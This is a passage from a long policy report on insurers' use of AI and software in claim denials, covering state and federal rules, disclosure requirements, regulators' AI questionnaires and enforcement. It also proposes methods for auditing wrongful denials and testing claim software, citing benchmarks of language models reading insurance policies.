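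Other states have passed similar laws, with important differences in wording. Suppose software recommends refusing to cover a knee operation, and a physician reads the recommendation, looks briefly at the chart and agrees.

- In Nebraska, whose law took effect in January 2026, AI may not be the "sole basis" for such a denial. The physician's brief look may be enough to comply.
- In Arizona, since July 2026, a medical director must review the denial personally and use independent medical judgment. The insurer would have to show that the physician had reasons beyond the recommendation.
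- In Texas, since September 2025, a reviewer may not use an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly." The patient could argue that the software had made part of the decision, while the insurer would answer that it had only given advice.

None of these laws covers homeowners' insurance claims. Florida legislators proposed a broader requirement in a 2025 bill that did not become law, and they filed it again for the 2026 session. It would require a qualified person to make any decision to deny all or part of an insurance claim, including a homeowner's, after analyzing the facts and the policy independently of the software. The insurer would also have to record who made the decision and when, which would help investigators identify adjusters who approve denials too quickly to have analyzed each claim, such as 200 in an hour.

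Even this bill would leave a large gap in property insurance. If software prices a $12,000 roof repair at $8,000, the insurer can say that it accepted the whole claim and only calculated the cost. A rule about denials would not clearly apply, even though the owner is $4,000 short.

### What insurers must publish

A 2024 federal regulation required insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the HealthCare.gov marketplaces to post their prior authorization figures for 2025 by March 31, 2026. The figures include the percentages of requests approved and denied, the percentage approved after appeal, and the average and median response times. Insurers must also list the services that need approval. An insurer breaks the rule if it posts nothing or posts false figures, but a high denial rate does not itself break any rule.

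KFF found several problems with the first year's reports. CMS offered a template, but most insurers used other formats. Because insurers had to post only percentages, a report that no appeals succeeded could mean that nobody appealed. For one large insurer, KFF could not find any marketplace figures.

The most serious gap in the reporting rules is that insurers do not have to publish a separate denial rate for each service. Suppose an insurer receives 9,000 requests for scans and denies 2 percent, and receives 1,000 for rehabilitation hospitals and denies 60 percent. It publishes an overall denial rate of 7.8 percent. The next year it receives 18,000 scan requests and again denies 2 percent, but it denies 80 percent of the 1,000 rehabilitation requests. The published rate falls to 6.1 percent, even though patients who need rehabilitation, such as those recovering from strokes, are more likely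 to be denied.

In July 2026 CMS told insurers that a page does not count as public if people cannot reach it through ordinary navigation, and that it expects them to include the underlying numbers. A proposed rule would require those numbers and the count of requests still denied after appeal, but not a breakdown by service. CMS is separately testing more detailed reports from Medicare Advantage insurers that volunteer, and the Trump administration has indicated that it wants to require such reports from the 2027 plan year.

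Massachusetts shows how a regulator can use more detailed data. In 2025 it required insurers to submit prior authorization data by type of service. It later barred them from requiring prior authorization for many services from in-network doctors, including physical therapy, for which insurers had received many requests and approved most of them.

These figures leave out the software's role. Nebraska requires insurers to tell patients and doctors if they use AI in these reviews, but a patient learns little about her own denial from such a notice. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied through technology such as AI. An insurer could truthfully report no such denials if a physician signed every letter. A count of the denied requests that the software had first flagged or recommended for denial would be more useful.

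### Supervising the software

State insurance commissioners, acting through the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, which each state can issue to its insurers as guidance. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, DC, had adopted it, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The bulletin covers property as well as health insurers and asks each company for a written program for governing its AI, including software from outside vendors.

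The bulletin's central term, "Adverse Consumer Outcome," means an AI decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates existing insurance standards. A wrongful denial would count as one only if it also broke a standard the regulator enforces, so the bulletin does not give policyholders a new right to a correct decision. A missing program, or a vendor's model that the insurer never tested, would be evidence of poor governance, but a well-documented program could still produce wrongful denials.

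To check these programs, twelve states began testing a set of questions for insurers in March 2026. The commissioners first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* notes that it is not a certification, a rating or a new law. NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) contains the August draft, which has four parts:

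- how many AI systems the insurer uses in each area, with separate rows for claims and prior authorization
- how it governs them, including whether a person is involved, how it finds errors and whether it cut staff when it introduced them
- details of each high-risk model, such as its limitations and the date of its last test
- the data the models use, such as aerial images, ZIP codes, crime statistics and race

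The last part could help examiners investigate allegations like Huskey's that State Farm screens claims using data that stand in for race. But the insurer sets the criteria for high-risk models, and regulators keep the answers confidential. The questions about high-risk models do not cover how often reviewers overrule the models or how long each denial takes.

The draft's definitions may also lead regulators to overlook important systems. It defines an AI model as something that learns from data. PxDx compares codes with a fixed list, so Cigna could leave it out of the count of models even if it met the broader definition of an AI system. The draft also distinguishes software that advises on a decision from software that only supplies information, and treats only the first as having a direct effect on consumers. Patients would put nH Predict in the first group, but UnitedHealth, which describes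 the estimate as a planning aid, could put it in the second.

Insurers' trade groups have criticized the project heavily, as Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. According to NAIC minutes, the life insurers' association suggested excluding algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions. That would spare insurers from documenting ordinary, decades-old statistical models and let examiners concentrate on newer risks. But it would also exclude almost every system that recommends denials, because insurers have a person sign the denials. The August draft keeps systems that advise people, and lets regulators limit their questions after insurers' first answers.

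Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, said that companies most consistently answer questions about governance by saying that a human is involved. In August he suggested a better test to the commissioners. The reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question the software, and the insurer should be able to show a case in which someone changed or stopped the software's result. One such case would prove only that overrides are possible, so an examiner should also ask how many there have been.

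The commissioners planned to consider a final version at their November 2026 meeting. They have been slower to agree on binding rules. Hilton (2025), in *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, described two camps that disagreed over whether to write a model law that states could enact.

According to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026), California's insurance department has asked insurers to describe their AI systems, vendors and oversight by December 30 and will hold a public workshop on possible safeguards on December 15.

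### Audits and fines

CMS announced audits of the new Medicare Advantage requirements when it issued its 2024 memo, according to DLA Piper's *CMS issues FAQ to Medicare Advantage organizations on new utilization management requirements* (2024). CMS can fine a plan or stop it from enrolling new members. When commenters on the criteria form raised enforcement, CMS replied that the subject was outside the form's scope and pointed them to the webpage where it posts its enforcement actions.

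The rule had no obvious effect on denials in its first months. UnitedHealth refused about the same share of nursing facility requests in June 2024 as in 2022. The high reversal rate on appeal cannot show how many of those denials broke the rule.

Two California agencies can fine insurers for violating the state's utilization review rules, according to a state Assembly analysis of SB 1120. The Department of Managed Health Care oversees most health plans, and the insurance commissioner oversees the rest. As of early December 2026, no fine under SB 1120 or the Medicare rule for letting software decide a health claim had attracted public notice.

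Small fines would do little to deter wrongful denials. By the earlier calculation, wrongly denying a $10,000 claim saves an insurer about $8,790 on average. If examiners catch one such denial in 50, each fine would have to exceed about $440,000 to make the denials unprofitable. Connecticut fined EviCore about $200 per violation. California can charge up to $10,000 for a willful violation of its claims rules, so the 398 violations it alleges against State Farm could cost the company at most about $4 million. An order to reopen every similar claim would be a stronger deterrent, because the insurer would also lose its savings from the denials that examiners missed.

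Property insurers have more experience with this kind of enforcement than health insurers. The Allstate settlement and the State Farm examination both began with regulators reading claim files. The twelve-state test could bring software into such examinations, since regulators can ask the questions under their existing examination powers. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's advice to insurers, warns that some states may make answering mandatory.

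### Who is left out

The rules that apply depend on the type of coverage, even when the same company and the same software handle the claim.

| Coverage | Must a person make the denial? | Must the insurer publish denial figures? | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Yes, a qualified health professional, if the denial is medical | Yes | CMS |
| Insured health plan in California | Yes, if the denial is medical | Not under the federal rule | State regulators |
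| Self-funded private employer plan | Not under federal rules, for the first decision | No | US Department of Labor |
| Homeowners policy | Generally no | No | State insurance department |

Members of self-funded plans have the weakest protection among patients, because California's SB 1120 and similar state laws do not cover them and the federal claims regulation requires a clinician only on appeal. Unless the plan's own documents set a stricter rule, software could issue the first denial. California's law would help these members indirectly if an insurer chose to use one process for all its customers, but the law does not require that.

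When a law requires a person to decide a claim, the insurer's easiest evidence of compliance is usually that person's signature. Under SB 1120, a physician who signs a denial without considering the patient's history breaks the law, but the denial letter looks the same either way. Unless insurers must log which records the physician opened, they might have no other evidence to provide.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

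On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override them. Respan (2026), a software vendor, describes the order as asserting federal authority over AI regulation. The administration argues that differing state rules burden companies that operate nationwide. But insurers already deal with 50 sets of state insurance laws, and the commissioners' common questionnaire is partly an attempt to reduce that burden.

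An executive order cannot repeal a state law; only Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court can displace one. Six months after the order, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that states were passing more AI laws and that Congress had stalled. Congress had not enacted a general override by early December 2026.

If Congress bans state AI laws, state rules on claims may still survive. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 generally protects state insurance laws from federal statutes that do not specifically concern insurance. A general ban could therefore leave SB 1120 in place unless Congress made clear that the ban covered insurance too. Insurers would probably ask for that wording, and state commissioners would probably oppose it.

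## Measuring wrongful denials by deciding a sample again

None of these rules requires an insurer to measure how often its denials are wrong. The most direct way to find out is to draw a random sample of previously decided claims and have independent experts decide each one again. The experts get the policy and the file as the insurer had it, but not the insurer's decision. The share of denied claims they would have approved is an estimate of the wrongful denial rate, counting denials that nobody appealed.

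### The inspector general's study

The closest existing model is HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The inspector general's staff asked 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which covered nearly 80 percent of the program's members, to list every denial they issued in the first week of June 2019. The staff drew 250 refusals of prior authorization and 250 refusals to pay for care already given from about 283,000 denials. They excluded 70 as ineligible, including duplicate bills and requests for extras that traditional Medicare does not cover.

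To reduce the work for the busiest insurers, the staff sampled a smaller share of their denials, then weighted the cases to correct for this. The two insurers with the most prior authorization denials supplied 50 cases, each standing for about 104 denials. The nine with the fewest supplied 120 cases, each standing for about 21.

Billing and coding specialists compared every case with the rules the insurer had cited. If a case depended on medical need, a physician in a suitable specialty read the records. When that physician found the care unnecessary, the denial counted as correct. When the physician found it necessary, a panel of three physicians had to agree before the denial counted as wrong. The procedure favored the insurers, because the panel double-checked findings against them but not most findings in their favor.

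| | Prior authorization denials | Payment denials |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 247 | 183 |
| Share that met the rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95 percent interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Share that met the rules and that the insurer reversed within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |

Three months later, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrongful prior authorization denials. They reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that someone appealed.

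Many of these denials came from criteria that insurers had added to Medicare's. One insurer refused an MRI to a 69-year-old whose hand still hurt five months after a fall, because the patient had not had an x-ray first. Another refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rules contain neither restriction. Other insurers demanded documents they did not need, including records of earlier Botox treatment that were already in the file.

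Most of the wrongful payment denials came from staff mistakes and badly programmed systems. On a $108 claim, one system picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be outside the network. The insurer found the fault only after the inspector general asked about the claim, and said it might have affected 163 others. One sampled error can thus lead an auditor to many others, which is especially useful when software handles the claims.

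### What insurers objected to

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, replied the next day. Its *Federal Government's Report on Medicare Advantage* (2022) called the sample "extraordinarily small" and pointed out that reviewers had faulted only 33 of the 247 prior authorization denials, and that insurers had already reversed seven of those.

Suppose an auditor draws 400 denials at random and finds 52 wrong, or 13 percent. The standard error is the square root of 0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 400, or about 1.7 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 9.7 to 16.3 percent. The margin would be almost the same whether the insurer had issued 100,000 denials or 10 million. The auditor would need 1,600 cases to halve the margin.

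The inspector general's smaller sample gave a wider interval, but even at its lower end, 8.9 percent, these insurers wrongly refused about 1,090 requests in one week. AHIP's objection is stronger when the study is used to judge a single insurer, because the sample had about 16 prior authorization denials per insurer. If two of those 16 were wrong, the insurer's true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 38 percent. One week in June may also not represent the whole year.

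AHIP also argued that many of the 33 cases showed a need for clearer federal guidance rather than improper conduct. HHS OIG partly agreed. Medicare's manual barred criteria "more restrictive" than Medicare's own, but CMS officials said insurers could add evidence-based criteria that did not contradict the coverage rules. HHS OIG could not tell whether CMS would accept, for example, requiring an x-ray before a CT scan. The 2024 rules restrict added criteria more tightly, so reviewers repeating the study on current denials would have a firmer standard.

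The inspector general's planned review of post-acute records will be a partial repeat. The review, announced in May 2026, is part of a series that the office expects to finish in fiscal 2028, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations' Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024).

### Sampling the denials that nobody appealed

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials in a year:

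| | Denials | Share wrong | Wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| Not appealed | 90,000 | 10% | 9,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 17% | 17,000 |

Seventeen percent of denials were wrong, though someone who looked only at appeals would conclude that 80 percent were. But even if the insurer reversed every wrongful denial that a patient appealed, more than half of its wrongful denials would stand.

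A random sample of 400 denials would contain about 40 that were appealed and 360 that were not, and reviewers would find about 68 wrong, or 17 percent. An auditor who wanted to study appeals more closely might instead draw 200 from each group. Reviewers would then find 160 wrong among the appealed denials and 20 among the others, or 45 percent of the sample. To recover the true rate, the auditor has to weight each group by its share of all denials, which gives 0.1 × 80 percent + 0.9 × 10 percent = 17 percent.

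### What the reviewers should see

Reviewers in the inspector general's 2022 study knew that the insurer had denied every case, and the coding specialists also read its reasons. That knowledge might have made them defer to the insurer or look harder for its mistakes. An auditor can avoid both by mixing in an equal number of approvals and removing from each file the decision, the letter to the patient, any software score and the insurer's internal notes. Reviewers would also find wrongful payments, which the 2022 study could not count.

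Reviewers should see only what was in the file when the claim was decided, so that they do not blame the insurer for a wound that became infected later. According to *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings* from Becker's, AHIP made a related complaint that the 2026 studies left out common reasons for reversals, such as doctors' offices adding missing information.

A reviewer limited to the insurer's file, however, would uphold the wrongful denial of the Crohn's patient's vitamin D test, because the file held only her bill. An auditor should therefore have reviewers decide first from the insurer's file and then from the patient's full medical record up to the same date. If they find 52 of 400 denials wrong on the file and another 24 wrong only on the full record, the wrongful denial rate is 19 percent. To prevent about a third of those errors, the insurer would need to ask doctors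 better questions rather than improve its reviewers' judgment.

US unemployment insurance already has an audit that gathers the facts again. Every week, each state draws random samples of paid and denied claims, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Investigators check the facts with claimants, employers and others, and record any errors and who was responsible. Each state samples 150 cases a year for each of three types of denial, and usually 480 paid claims.

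Georgia's results show why reviewers need to gather new facts. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, reports that 35 percent of the state's denials for insufficient past earnings were improper in 2023, compared with 11 percent nationally. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98 percent of the errors in those denials, so a reviewer who reread the same records would have repeated most of the mistakes.

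Auditors should count faulty procedure separately from wrong results, as California's denials for insufficient earnings illustrate. About 97 percent of them contained some error, but only 26 percent were improper. In most of the other denials with errors, the state had mishandled a required check of the worker's earnings in a different period, and a proper check would not have changed the result.

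Facts are harder to gather again for denied claims than for paid ones. In the department's 2024 figures, investigators did not interview the claimant in 41 to 56 percent of denied cases, depending on the type of denial, compared with 19 percent of paid cases. An insurance auditor should expect the same difficulty with patients who have died, moved or given up.

### When reviewers disagree

Experts often judge the same file differently. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 physicians rated the same 319 cases for harm caused by medical care. Their agreement was 0.28 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither experience nor earlier work as a reviewer detectably affected a physician's ratings.

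Suppose two reviewers each decide the same 400 denials, and each finds 52 wrong. They agree that 20 are wrong and 316 are right, and split on the other 64. They agree on 84 percent of the denials, but would have agreed on 77 percent by chance, so their kappa is only 0.29. The wrongful denial rate is 5 percent if both reviewers must find an error and 21 percent if either one is enough. That range is wider than the sampling interval around each reviewer's own rate of 13 percent, which runs from 9.7 to 16.3 percent, so an auditor who reports only the sampling margin overstates the audit's precision.

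A single reviewer would not have revealed this uncertainty. An auditor should have two people decide every case separately, publish how often they agreed and send the cases they disagreed on to a third. Studies of disability claims offer a precedent. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, pairs of peers assessed 240 randomly chosen medical reports on people seeking disability pensions, and all the peers assessed another 20 so that researchers could measure their agreement.

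Giving reviewers a structured set of questions should help them agree. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* describes a review of 23 studies from 12 countries, in which experts' judgments of people's capacity to work showed low to fair reproducibility. Evaluations with structured procedures and measures were more reproducible. For a nursing home stay, reviewers could record on a form whether the patient needed skilled care, whether she needed it daily and which page of the record shows it.

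Some cases will still have no clear answer, and reviewers should be free to say so. If they find 52 denials wrong, 308 right and 40 unclear, the auditor can report that between 13 and 23 percent of the denials were wrong. Forcing reviewers to decide the unclear cases would make the figure more exact but no more accurate.

Reviewers should also record why a case is unclear. If a fact is missing, the insurer should have asked for it. If the policy's wording supports two reasonable readings, the law may already settle the question, because courts generally read an ambiguous homeowners policy against the insurer. The auditor should have a lawyer decide these points in advance, since physicians have no special skill at reading contracts.

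### Comparing wrongful denials with wrongful payments

An insurer that makes mistakes in both directions may simply be careless. To find out whether its mistakes tilt toward its own interests, an auditor has to compare them. Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 requests, and reviewers find that 5 percent of its denials and 5 percent of its approvals were wrong:

| | Wrongful denials | Wrongful payments |
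|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 denials | 9,000 approvals |
| Share wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Number wrong | 50 | 450 |
| Average value | $10,000 | $500 |
| Total value | $500,000 | $225,000 |

The error rates are equal, but there are nine times as many errors in the policyholder's favor as in the insurer's. The insurer still keeps $275,000 more than it should, because its reviewers concentrate on expensive care. An insurer could truthfully publish either the error rates or the error counts and appear fair or even generous.

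Equal dollar totals would not mean equal treatment either. If the insurer has 50,000 members, the wrongful payments cost each of them $4.50, while the wrongful denials cost 50 people $10,000 each. People buy insurance to avoid large losses by paying a small, certain amount, so most would probably accept somewhat more wrongful payments in return for fewer wrongful denials. The totals can also hide a bias against one group. An insurer that wrongly denies $500,000 of rehabilitation and wrongly pays for $500,000 of scans gains nothing overall, but stroke patients lose care they were owed. An auditor should therefore report both errors by type of service.

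Estimating dollar totals takes larger samples than estimating error rates, because a few expensive claims can dominate the total. Sampling expensive claims at a higher rate, and weighting the results to correct for it, reduces the problem.

In Medicare, the government regularly estimates the rate of improper payments but not the rate of wrongful denials. CMS (2026) estimated that 6.55 percent of traditional Medicare's payments in fiscal 2025, or $28.83 billion, were improper. That figure includes underpayments and payments with too little documentation to judge. CMS's auditors also check samples of Medicare Advantage denials, but HHS OIG noted that they do not calculate the rate of inappropriate denials.

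The unemployment insurance program comes closer to measuring both. The federal government's page on *Federal State Unemployment Insurance* gives an accuracy rate of 85.1 percent for $37.7 billion of payments in fiscal 2025, which means about $5.6 billion was paid improperly. O'Rourke puts improper denials at between 9 and 19 percent of all denials over the past ten years. The two rates can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of dollars and the second a share of denials. The Labor Department does not estimate the benefits lost to improper denials. A 1998 pilot study put them at just over 3 percent of benefits paid, which would be about $1.1 billion today. If that estimate still holds, the program's mistakes favor claimants in dollar terms, even though many eligible workers get nothing.

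### Inspecting the damage again

Reviewers cannot decide a hail claim again from the file alone if the adjuster missed half of the damage. Someone has to look at the roof, preferably before the owner repairs it. The auditor would need to draw the sample every week, as the unemployment program does, and send an inspector within days of the insurer's decision.

The inspector should have the policy and the date of the storm, but not the insurer's estimate. He would measure the roof, photograph each slope, judge which damage the policy covers and price the repair using local contractors' bids as well as the insurer's price list, because using only the list would repeat any error in it. Afterward he could compare his photographs with the insurer's to exclude damage from a later storm. For roofs that owners have already repaired, he would have to rely on old photographs and the contractor's invoice,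 and the auditor should report those results separately.

The sample should include claims that the insurer paid, because a low estimate can leave a policyholder underpaid. For these claims, the auditor compares two dollar estimates, which will rarely match even when both are careful. Suppose inspectors price 200 roofs, and the insurer's estimates average $900 less than theirs. If the differences have a standard deviation of about $3,000, the margin of error is about $420, so the insurer is underestimating by somewhere between $480 and $1,320 per roof on average. The auditor can establish this even if no single estimate is clearly wrong. Sending a second inspector to some of the roofs would test whether the auditor's inspectors price too high.

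Inspections would also find wrongful payments, as when an insurer has paid for a roof that was merely old.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor that the insurer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, since it could lose the next contract if it finds many wrongful denials. An auditor chosen by hospitals or policyholders' lawyers would have the opposite incentive. Paying the auditor for each error it finds would be no better, because it would give the auditor a financial reason to find errors. WISeR has the same flaw, since its contractors earn money from denials.

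The regulator could assign an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms and charge the insurer a fixed fee per case, whatever the findings. Reviewers should not work for insurers or for providers whose claims they might judge. An employer with a self-funded plan saves money when the plan denies a claim, so its employees should have a say in choosing the auditor.

The unemployment program is less independent than this, because each state in effect audits itself. The Labor Department sets the rules and deadlines, and its *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) instructs state agencies on completing their own samples of paid and denied claims. This arrangement keeps costs low enough to do the work every week, but it gives the auditors a reason to be lenient with their colleagues.

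Who controls the records matters as much as who pays the auditor. The inspector general chose its own reviewers, but it relied on records that insurers submitted and could not verify that they were complete. An auditor should draw the sample from the insurer's complete log of decisions, check the log against the totals the insurer reports to regulators, and copy the selected files before the insurer knows which ones they are. A second firm could decide a random tenth of the cases again. Regulators may also prefer not to learn that a company they oversee has been denying valid claims, so regulators should have to publish the method in advance and the results afterward, without patients' names. State commissioners could request those results through the AI questionnaire they are testing.

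The cost would be modest for a large insurer. At $500 per review, having two people decide each of 400 denials and 400 approvals would cost $800,000. For a company that issues 100,000 denials a year, that is $8 per denial, about a seventh of the $57.50 that appeals cost per denial in the earlier example.

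## Testing the software against the policy

An auditor can learn from a random sample that an insurer wrongly denies 13 percent of claims, but not why. The insurer's reviewers may be careless, doctors' offices may leave out facts, or the software may depart from the policy. To tell these causes apart, the auditor has to run the software on chosen cases and study how the insurer built and adjusted it. This requires a version of the policy precise enough to check the software's answers against.

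### Turning a clause into conditions

Apart from formalities such as the doctor's certification, Medicare sets five conditions for covering a stay in a skilled nursing facility, and coverage continues only while all five hold.

| Condition | Where the answer comes from | Judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has used no more than 100 covered days | Payment records | None |
| The care is for a condition that the hospital treated or that arose in the facility | Medical records | Little |
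| The care requires a nurse or therapist | Doctor's orders and Medicare's list of examples | Some |
| The need is daily | Treatment schedule | Little |
| As a practical matter, the patient can get the care only as an inpatient | Patient's condition, home and local services | A lot |

The 83-year-old woman with the broken hip meets all five conditions on day 17 because her infection arose in the facility and needs daily treatment there. The conditions don't include how long similar patients stayed.

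A programmer could easily misread "daily" as seven days a week. Medicare accepts therapy five days a week as daily if the facility does not offer it every day. Software that required seven days would wrongly end coverage for many people recovering from strokes and fractures. Whether a patient could manage at home is harder to judge, and a program should refer that question to a person and record the answer and the reasons.

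### Contracts written as code

Lawyers and programmers can encode a whole policy this way, but doing it by hand is slow. *Equitable Access to Justice* (2024) argued that language models could do the encoding and that regulators could then audit contracts as programs. Early results were poor. In *Using Large Language Models for Generating Smart Contracts for Health Insurance*, Kang (2024) had models write code from Medicare's official booklet, and they failed on the more complex scenarios.

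*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) got better results by telling the models which facts every claim would contain. For a simplified policy that pays cash for hospital stays, three of four models wrote programs that answered all nine test questions correctly every time. For two fertility benefits in a real student health plan, programs by OpenAI's o1 were right 95 and 87 percent of the time, while programs by the other three models scored between 37 and 72 percent.

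One fertility clause shows how such programs fail. It requires women aged 39 or older to have had a hormone test within the past six months. For women under 40, only the latest test result counts, but from age 40 every earlier result must also be below a limit. A program written by GPT-4o included the rule about earlier results but left out the six-month rule. It would approve a 39-year-old whose only test was eight months old, although the clause excludes her. An auditor who tested only patients aged 30 and 45 might miss this error, so the test patients should include women aged 38, 39 and 40.

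Writing a policy as code can also expose mistakes in software that an organization already uses. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that writing France's family benefits law in Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, revealed a bug in the official software, which departed from the legislature's intent on some fine distinctions.

### Building cases with agreed answers

The auditor next needs claim files whose correct outcome is known. Pairs of experts can determine the correct outcomes, as in the sample audit. The files should include obvious approvals and denials, files that fail only one condition, and files that contain a mistake insurers have made.

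The appeals in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) include examples of such mistakes. In one, the plan refuses care to a professional violinist who meets all its criteria, citing a minimum length of treatment that the criteria don't contain. In another, the plan counts five weeks of physical therapy when the records document seven. Software that upheld either denial would repeat the plan's mistake.

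Borderline cases are harder to invent, because people tend to think of the disputes they already know. To generate them, Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models each turn ten provisions of European Union law into a tree of conditions. A solver, a program that searches combinations of true and false, then listed the situations in which two versions of a provision gave different results. Another model turned some of these into short stories for a legal expert to judge. The models split into two camps over whether the EU's AI Act bans police systems that categorize people by race, a point on which legal commentators also disagree.

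An auditor could do this with the nursing facility test. Suppose one version counts a daughter who is willing to learn to give infusions as care available at home, and another version does not. The solver would find a patient with such a daughter, and the experts could decide the patient's case. If the experts also disagree, the auditor should label it unclear. For insurance questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, the permitted answers are yes, no and "it's ambiguous," which applies where the people who judged a case disagreed strongly (*Thomson*, 2026).

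### How accurately models read policies

The largest recent test of this kind is *InsClaimBench* (2026), by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities. It contains 3,780 invented auto, property and health insurance claims based on real claim materials. Claims experts checked about a tenth of them and agreed with the reference answer on whether to pay 96.8 percent of the time. The experts in each of two pairs also agreed closely with each other, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.81.

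The researchers then made thousands of pairs of claims that differ in selected facts. They checked whether a model's intermediate conclusions, such as whether an exclusion applies, changed when they should have and otherwise stayed the same.

| Model | Correct on whether to pay | Correct on whether and how much | Conclusions that changed when they should | Conclusions that stayed when they should |
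|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 64% | 60% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80% | 70% | 68% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 73% | 69% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | 69% | 62% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 77% | 65% | 60% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74% | 48% | 52% | 94% |

GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.5 percent of individual rules correctly but got every rule right in only 36.9 percent of claims. Most of the difference arises because the chance of an error grows with the number of rules. A claim involves about 23 rules on average, and 0.955 to the 23rd power is about 0.35. A vendor that advertises 95 percent accuracy per rule may therefore be selling a tool that makes at least one mistake on most claims.

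Many of those mistakes did not change the outcome. In 48 percent of claims, GPT-5.6 Sol got at least one rule wrong and still decided correctly whether to pay. An auditor should check the steps as well as the result, because a faulty step that does no harm in one claim can cause a denial in another. All six models were least accurate on medical claims, getting between 65 and 74 percent of payment decisions right. Accuracy could be lower on real files, which are messier than invented ones, but newer models or software built for the job could do better.

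Models also have to find the right passage. A plan's rule on insulin pumps, for example, may be in the section on medical equipment rather than the one on diabetes. Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026), in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, tested this with 814 procedure codes in each of seven health plans. GPT-4.1 matched past human determinations 82 percent of the time when given the whole plan document and 92 percent when given only the relevant passages. Two other models reached 94 percent with only the relevant passages.

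Working through a whole review is much harder than answering a question about a policy. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in a simulation of 20 healthcare programs with a handbook of 1,290 documents. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28 percent of all tasks and 41 percent of those where it acted as the insurer's reviewer. An agent passed a task only if both its actions and its written work were right, so some failures may have included a correct decision.

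### Changing a fact the policy ignores

Accuracy alone does not show whether an insurer's finances affect the software's decisions. To test that, the auditor makes two copies of a claim file, changes one fact that should not matter, and runs both. The software should give the same answer for both copies, so the experts don't need to agree on which answer is right.

Kant and colleagues' hospital policy excludes injuries that arise from police service. One question was whether it covers an off-duty police officer whose son bit his ankle. It does, but six of the seven models that answered directly, without writing a program, got the question wrong every time. If an auditor changed the man's job to teacher and the answer became yes, the software would be basing its answer on his occupation when only the cause of the injury matters.

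The same method can test whether money or neighborhood affects the software's decision. An auditor could take the file of the woman with the infected wound and change only whether the insurer or a medical group bears the cost of her stay. For an employer plan, the auditor could change the plan from insured to self-funded. Testing for neighborhood takes more care, because where a patient lives can affect whether a nurse can visit her at home. The two files should list the same home services and differ only in the address.

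Suppose the auditor runs 200 pairs and the software's recommendation changes in 14. In 12 of those, it recommends denial when the insurer pays and approval when someone else does. In the other two, it does the reverse. If the software had no bias toward either payer, a split at least that lopsided would happen only about 1 percent of the time.

The auditor should also run identical files twice, since language models can give different answers to the same question. Their answers can also change with the wording. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models about 138 invented insurance disputes and phrased each question nine ways. In all but nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model answered that the policy covered the loss under some phrasings and that it did not under others. Some of the phrasings contained double negatives that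 also confuse people, and the strongest model tested was GPT-4, which is now old. But the result is still a reason to examine the instructions an insurer gives its model. *Prompting from the bench* warns of "prompt shopping," in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the desired answer.

### Changing a fact that decides the claim

Software that denied everything would pass the previous test, so the auditor also has to change facts that should reverse the answer. In one dispute from Purushothama and colleagues, a home policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. A sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17 percent of people thought the policy covered this, while GPT-4 strongly favored coverage. If an auditor replaced the paint with water, the answer should change to yes. Software that answered yes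 to both versions would be ignoring the policy's requirement that the damage come from water.

Models in *InsClaimBench* were much worse at making necessary changes than at avoiding unnecessary ones. Qwen3.5 27B kept 94 percent of the conclusions it should have kept but changed only 52 percent of those it should have changed. In claim review, a model with this weakness could leave an earlier denial in place despite a new diagnosis or a corrected date.

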